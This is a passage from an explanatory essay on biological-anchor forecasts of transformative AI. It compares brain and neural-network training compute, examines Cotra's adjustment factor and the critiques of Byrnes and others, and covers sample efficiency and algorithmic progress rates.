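For networks, he mostly used published estimates of their training FLOP. The table shows some of his results.

| System | Net training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Visual cortex of an owl monkey | 10^21 |
| CLIP, an image-recognition model | 10^21 |
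| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a model that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Human brain | 10^25 |

His human total is ten times Cotra's, so on his scale Grok 4's training took 50 lifetimes of computation. He estimates that synapses receive about one signal per second on average, and that 100 is closer to their maximum. He uses 100 because a network on a chip normally processes every connection at every step, while a synapse is active only when a signal arrives. This conversion accounts for two of the 25 orders of magnitude in his human total, and others might reasonably choose a different one.

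The ranking is most convincing where a network and part of a brain do the same job. CLIP recognises images, and Cannell places it between a monkey's visual system and a person's. He also cites brain-imaging studies that found similar internal representations in language models and the brain's language areas.

Comparisons with whole animals are weaker. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video and was then trained by reinforcement learning until it could craft diamond tools. Its total computation is 25 times a cat's. A commenter who helped organise a Minecraft competition for AI objected to Cannell's original claim that VPT played as well as expert humans, and Cannell withdrew the claim. The commenter also rated VPT well below a cat, because a simulated world is much less varied than the real one, and VPT may have memorised common strategies without being able to plan. Cannell replied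 that many house cats see little beyond one house and aren't good at planning either. The disagreement is hard to settle by experiment because nobody has a test that both a cat and VPT could take.

Cannell can estimate training compute for every system on the list, but he ranked the systems by intelligence using his own judgment, which is a serious problem for the scale. He imagined a committee of experts doing the ranking, but no such committee met.

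Another commenter pointed to PaLM, a Google language model that took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and seemed far less capable than a person. Cannell answered that PaLM should be compared with the brain's language areas alone, and that his model predicts only a correlation. He argued that a network with as much training compute as a brain also needs a suitable design and suitable data, so any one such network has only a small chance of being generally intelligent. This is a fair defence, but it means the scale can't predict much about a particular run.

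Later results show that the correlation can be loose among similar models. The DatologyAI team trained a model on carefully selected text with 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and it outperformed a model trained with more than ten times as much (1.9 × 10^23). Among much larger models, Transformer reported that Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than two smaller models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Transformer also reported that GPT-5 used less compute for its initial training on text than OpenAI's previous model. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

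Some published figures can't be used to test Cannell's claim because they were inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute this way when a developer discloses too little, as it did to get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. A scale that relates compute to ability would fit such an estimate almost automatically, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave these estimates out when they study how scores depend on compute.

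## How is the total turned into an estimate for transformative AI?

Cotra used the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP as a starting point and never proposed that it would be enough to train a transformative model. She multiplied it by an adjustment factor to allow for machines learning less efficiently than brains, then lowered the probability she gave to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Her median was about 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the lifetime total. These adjustments affect her estimate far more than the details of the brain calculation do, and the evidence for them is weaker.

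### How does the 2020 report adjust the total?

Cotra multiplied her distribution for the lifetime total, centred on 10^24 FLOP, by a distribution for the adjustment factor. The second distribution is a log-normal skewed so that very high values are more likely than very low ones. Its median is about 3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), and she gives its standard deviation as about 5 orders of magnitude.

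So she thought there was a 50% chance that a thousand lifetimes of computation would be enough, with a long tail of probability on much larger amounts. The factor of a thousand assumes a project that starts with the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and has about two to five years to work on the problem. She accounted for later improvements in algorithms separately in her forecast.

If the standard deviation is 1.22 OOM for the brain rate and 5 OOM for the adjustment factor, the factor accounts for 94% of the variance in the result. With the wider distribution for the brain rate (2.38 OOM), it still accounts for 82%. Measuring the brain rate exactly would therefore hardly narrow the forecast.

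### Why a thousand?

Cotra wrote that she settled on 3 OOM "somewhat arbitrarily", but she gave four reasons for a large shift. One was that models already needed far more data than a person gets. GPT-3 read 100 lifetimes' worth of text, AlphaStar learned from about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, learned from about 200. None of these models was transformative, and she doubted that a transformative one would need much less.

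These numbers measure data, but the adjustment factor multiplies computation. GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of text with only a third of the brain's lifetime computation, because training took about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second of reading, 300 times less than the brain rate. A model that needs 100 times as much data as a person needs 100 times as much computation only if it also uses as much computation per second of data as a brain.

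Cotra thought a transformative model would probably use about 10^16 FLOP for each second's worth of data, ten times the brain's rate. On the trends she was extrapolating, a model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes about 100 times the computation. This argument overlaps with the data argument, because both rely on large networks needing many examples, so adding the two shifts together would exaggerate the total.

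Cotra also thought babies may be born with some grasp of what faces look like, how languages work, or how objects behave. Developers might need trial and error to build this knowledge into a model, or the model might need extra computation to learn it. She expected this to add only "somewhat more" computation.

The largest shift comes from an analogy with engineering. Cotra likens the brain's FLOP/s to the energy a device uses while it runs, and the FLOP it performs over a lifetime to the energy needed to make the device. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had compared inventions with their natural counterparts. In Cotra's summary of his findings, inventions tend to need 1 to 3 OOM more energy to run than those counterparts and 3 to 5 OOM more to make. A dialysis machine, for example, uses a few hundred times as much power as kidneys do. A solar panel captures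 sunlight a little more efficiently than a leaf, but takes about 10,000 times as long to capture as much energy as went into making it.

The manufacturing figures are rough. Christiano often estimated the energy in a device by dividing its price by five cents per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate treats wages, research and profit as energy too. For living tissue he counted little more than the calories in it. He thought this might overstate nature's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

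Scott Alexander's blog post *Open Thread 422* quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who raised another problem while discussing Cotra's related estimate that machines are about 2.5 OOM worse than the brain. He pointed out that most of her comparisons, such as dialysis machines and solar panels, had little to do with machine learning and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. I think this is the most damaging objection to the engineering analogy, because a factor that describes the algorithms of 2020 ought to depend on those algorithms. The data argument does depend on them, which makes it the best of the four despite the mismatch between data and computation.

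### Why do summaries give 10^28 instead of 10^27?

Multiplying 10^24 by a thousand gives 10^27, but the median usually quoted for the lifetime anchor is 10^28. Epoch AI gives both numbers without explaining the difference, which comes from a last step in which Cotra adjusted the estimate to account for what companies had not done.

Her distribution implied a substantial chance that a transformative model could be trained with less computation than AlphaStar, which cost around $1 million to train, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would buy enough. Many companies could have afforded that. She reasoned that if that much computation were enough, one of them would probably have trained such a model already, or models on that scale would at least be having a massive economic impact.

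She therefore set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and left everything above 10^27 unchanged. In between, the share she kept rises linearly on a logarithmic scale: a quarter at 10^24 (the standard lifetime total), half at 10^25 and three-quarters at 10^26. This removed about 30% of the distribution, and she scaled up the rest to total 100%.

Removing the lowest 30% of the distribution raises the median to the amount that had 35% of the original probability above it, since 35% is half of the remaining 70%. Cotra puts the new median at about 10^28 FLOP.

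Her stated standard deviation of 5 OOM doesn't quite fit these numbers. Combined with 1.22 OOM for the brain rate, a symmetric bell curve that wide would lose 35% of its probability and have a median of about 2 × 10^29. A strongly skewed curve fits better if 5 OOM is its scale parameter, which is larger than its standard deviation. That curve loses about 25% and has a median of 10^28.1. If this is what she did, the factor's actual standard deviation is about 3 OOM, and the factor accounts for 86% of the variance instead of 94%.

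The argument from what companies hadn't done was fairly weak in 2020 for amounts like 10^26 FLOP, which nobody had tried, and the sloping cut-off reflects that. The argument is stronger now because the largest known run has used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with better methods than those of 2020. If no current model is transformative, 2020 methods would have needed more than that, which rules out most of the range that Cotra only discounted.

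She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of just 5% in her overall forecast, partly because of this step.

### Does the factor count inefficiency twice?

Steven Byrnes thought the adjustment factor should be far smaller. His 2021 post assumed a learning algorithm like the brain's and unlike today's networks. It also assumed that people could understand this algorithm, though nobody does yet, and that someone will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI. He didn't fully believe these assumptions and offered no evidence for them, but he wanted to know what would follow from them.

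He mainly objects to the engineering analogy. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP/s, the units of human-made machines, so multiplying by a further factor for the inefficiency of those machines counts that inefficiency twice.

Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. If a computer performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, matching a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Adding another 3 OOM on the grounds that inventions are generally worse than organs would raise the estimate to 200 megawatts, which makes no sense. His efficiency figure is much too low by today's standards, since Grok 4's training implies only about 2 kilowatts for 10^15 FLOP/s, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

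He is right about the energy used while running. But Carlsmith's figure is for a computer that already has the right software, so it doesn't allow for engineers' learning algorithms being worse than the brain's. Cotra's factor should measure that separate shortcoming. Byrnes rules it out by assuming that engineers have found an algorithm like the brain's.

Two more of Cotra's reasons fail under the same assumption. An algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain does, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the trends that link data to model size in today's networks. The assumption doesn't fully answer her argument about inborn knowledge, because knowing how a child learns doesn't tell an engineer what the child already knows at birth. Byrnes replied to only a couple of her reasons.

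He also rejected her argument about what companies hadn't done, since no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

### Could the factor be less than one?

Byrnes went further and guessed that the factor would be well below one once engineers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He reasoned that running an algorithm directly takes much less computation than simulating a machine that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

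He also gives the example of neuron circuits that produce a steady rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating a circuit of 30 neurons means tracking every neuron and connection, but a programmer could replace the whole circuit with one line of code for a sine wave. Chips are also perhaps 10 million times faster than neurons, so they can use step-by-step methods that would be too slow for a brain.

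Carlsmith's view that a program may not need to model every synapse allows for this kind of saving. The size of the saving is unknown, because nobody can yet write down the function of the parts of the cortex that people use to reason. A rhythm generator is one of the few circuits whose function is simple enough to write down.

Byrnes and Cotra can both be right, since Cotra was asking about the methods of 2020 and Byrnes about a method that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes expected such an algorithm to be cheap to train, quite possibly for less than $10 million, and guessed that turning an early version into an industrial system would take three to six years. If a forecast used his answer, the date would depend on when someone discovers the algorithm rather than on computation, and the brain's lifetime total can't help predict that discovery.

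### How have later writers used the unadjusted total?

Some later writers left out the adjustment factor. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP directly to set a latest date by which developers should be able to build human-level AI. This assumes that computation will be the main bottleneck and that developers won't be much worse than nature at turning computation into intelligence.

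The post also ignores future improvements in algorithms because it assumes that they cancel out the inefficiency of today's. The author thinks that if developers had enough compute tomorrow, their algorithms would probably not be much worse than nature's. If they get enough only in 20 years, after six orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, then today's algorithms must be very bad at using that much compute, and the progress only makes up for that. Cotra told the author that this assumption was reasonable.

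The lifetime figure has not worked well as an upper bound. The largest known run used 50 times as much computation as the top of the post's main range. If current models don't already match an adult at everything that matters, then either developers are at least 50 times less efficient than a brain or the brain rate is higher than 10^16 FLOP/s. The author expected that developers might not find a design as efficient as the brain's, and so included the amount of computation that evolution used as a fallback. Those estimates range from 10^31 FLOP, for a greatly accelerated version of evolution, to 10^43 FLOP.

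*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, instead uses the same total to estimate how much AI software could improve. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, based on the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 being as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those FLOP were as useful as one of a brain's, GPT-6 would use 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so software would have at least 5 orders of magnitude of improvement left.

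A large adjustment factor means that transformative AI is further away in Cotra's forecast, but in Forethought's it means that there is more room for rapid progress once AI systems can improve their own software.

Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because the brain isn't the most efficient learner possible. People spend little of their time on focused study, their learning material could be much better, and the brain evolved through a blind search under biological constraints. The total comes to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

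Both parts of that sum are shaky, and Forethought presents it as a rough research note. The 10^29 FLOP figure was a projection, 200 times the compute of the largest known training run. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the shortfall would be 2.7 OOM, and that assumes Grok 4 is as capable as an adult. Taken literally, the extra 4 to 10 OOM would let a developer use only 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP to train a system as capable as a person. An H100 chip could perform the smaller number of operations in a tenth of a second. Such gains seem more likely to run out long before that point.

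### Does learning from less data take less computation?

The data argument for the factor has come up again in a debate about sample efficiency, meaning how much a person or model can learn from a given amount of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The largest language models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, although his figures give a ratio of at least about 50,000.

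By this measure, the gap was also larger in 2020 than Cotra thought. She compared GPT-3 with someone who reads without a break for a billion seconds, which comes to 3 billion tokens. Patel more realistically assumes that a person takes in 200 million words by adulthood, so GPT-3 was trained on about 1,500 lifetimes of language instead of 100.

Patel considers several possible explanations for the gap. He notes that the human genome is far too small to store what a model learns, which counts against the idea that evolution did most of the training. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but each of its 3 billion letters takes only two bits, so Cotra's figure of 750 megabytes makes his case stronger. What children learn from seeing and touching things also seems unlikely to explain the gap, because people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others.

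The brain's size is a third possibility. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, while he puts the largest models at around 5 trillion parameters, and larger models can learn more from the same data. The standard formula for this, from DeepMind's *Chinchilla* paper, predicts a model's error as

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Making N infinite removes only the middle term. Patel calculates that a model could then reach the same error with about a tenth of the data, which is far too little to explain the gap.

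A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, to which Byrnes replied in the comments, takes the opposite view and attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, roads and other people. In a 2018 experiment, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but they needed more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects in it, because they could no longer use what they already knew.

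The author also corrects LeCun's estimate of how much children see. Measurements from guinea pigs suggest that each fibre in the optic nerve carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes. Even at that lower rate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain roughly 300 terabytes, about four times the storage size of the largest openly described text collections. Byrnes replied that this visual data can't matter much and, like Patel, pointed to people born blind.

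The post's claim that methods for learning from less data usually require more computation is more useful for the adjustment factor. A model trained on the same text four times does almost as well as one trained on four times as much new text, so repeating the text cuts the data by a factor of four and leaves the FLOP unchanged. Another method uses a model to write new documents based on pairs of similar ones in the collection. It achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given, but the developer also had to train and run the model that did the writing. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, outscored the human benchmark on average after only two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, but it used more computation on each moment of play.

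Some training methods reduce both the data and the computation needed. In one experiment, a language model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast after researchers first trained it on patterns from simple artificial grids. But the author expects most future gains to trade more computation for less data. If that is right, the factor could stay near 1,000 in FLOP even if machines came to need no more data than people.

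Byrnes has said that he expects a small factor less because of data than because of his own estimate of how much computation the brain does. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system with human abilities from scratch. At 10^14 FLOP/s, such a card would take 32 years to perform 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime total. In one year it would perform 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.3% of the total. The post's author thinks training would require at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer card. Over a year, that would come to more than three times the lifetime total.

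They also disagree about whether a brain's replay of past experience counts as extra data. The author treats replay as a way to learn more from each experience. Byrnes points out that someone replaying a memory pays little attention to anything new, so replay takes the place of fresh experience.

### How quickly does the factor shrink?

Because Cotra's factor describes the methods of 2020, every later improvement in algorithms reduces it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concludes that she badly underestimated the speed of those improvements, and that this is the main reason her median date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks too late.

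Her evidence came mostly from image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower gain for transformative AI, about 1.3 times a year, because researchers could work directly on the image benchmark but not on a task that no machine had yet performed. Data for 2020 to 2025 put the gain at about 3 times a year. Alexander explains that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

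The table shows how long each rate takes to cancel the factor, for both the original median of 1,000 and the 10,000 implied by the median of 10^28.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to cancel a factor of 1,000 | Years to cancel a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 26 | 35 |
| 1.7 times (the image classifiers) | 13 | 18 |
| 3 times (2020 to 2025) | 6 | 8 |

Starting from July 2020, the fastest rate of algorithmic progress would cancel a factor of 1,000 by about the end of 2026. This assumes that the rate holds and that gains on today's language models carry over to the tasks a transformative model must do. Cotra capped how far algorithms could improve under each of her hypotheses. Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example, and thinks most of the progress has come from more and better data. Such data can still reduce the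 FLOP needed for a given ability, but it doesn't make a machine learn more like a child.

The final date depends heavily on the growth rates. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox replaced the model's growth rates with more recent estimates in 2025, it gave 2030.

Alexander thinks the choice of biological anchor mattered much less, because Cotra's highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancelled out and keeping only the middle one would barely have changed her result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, arguing that the compute requirement is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. According to that reply, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the requirement.
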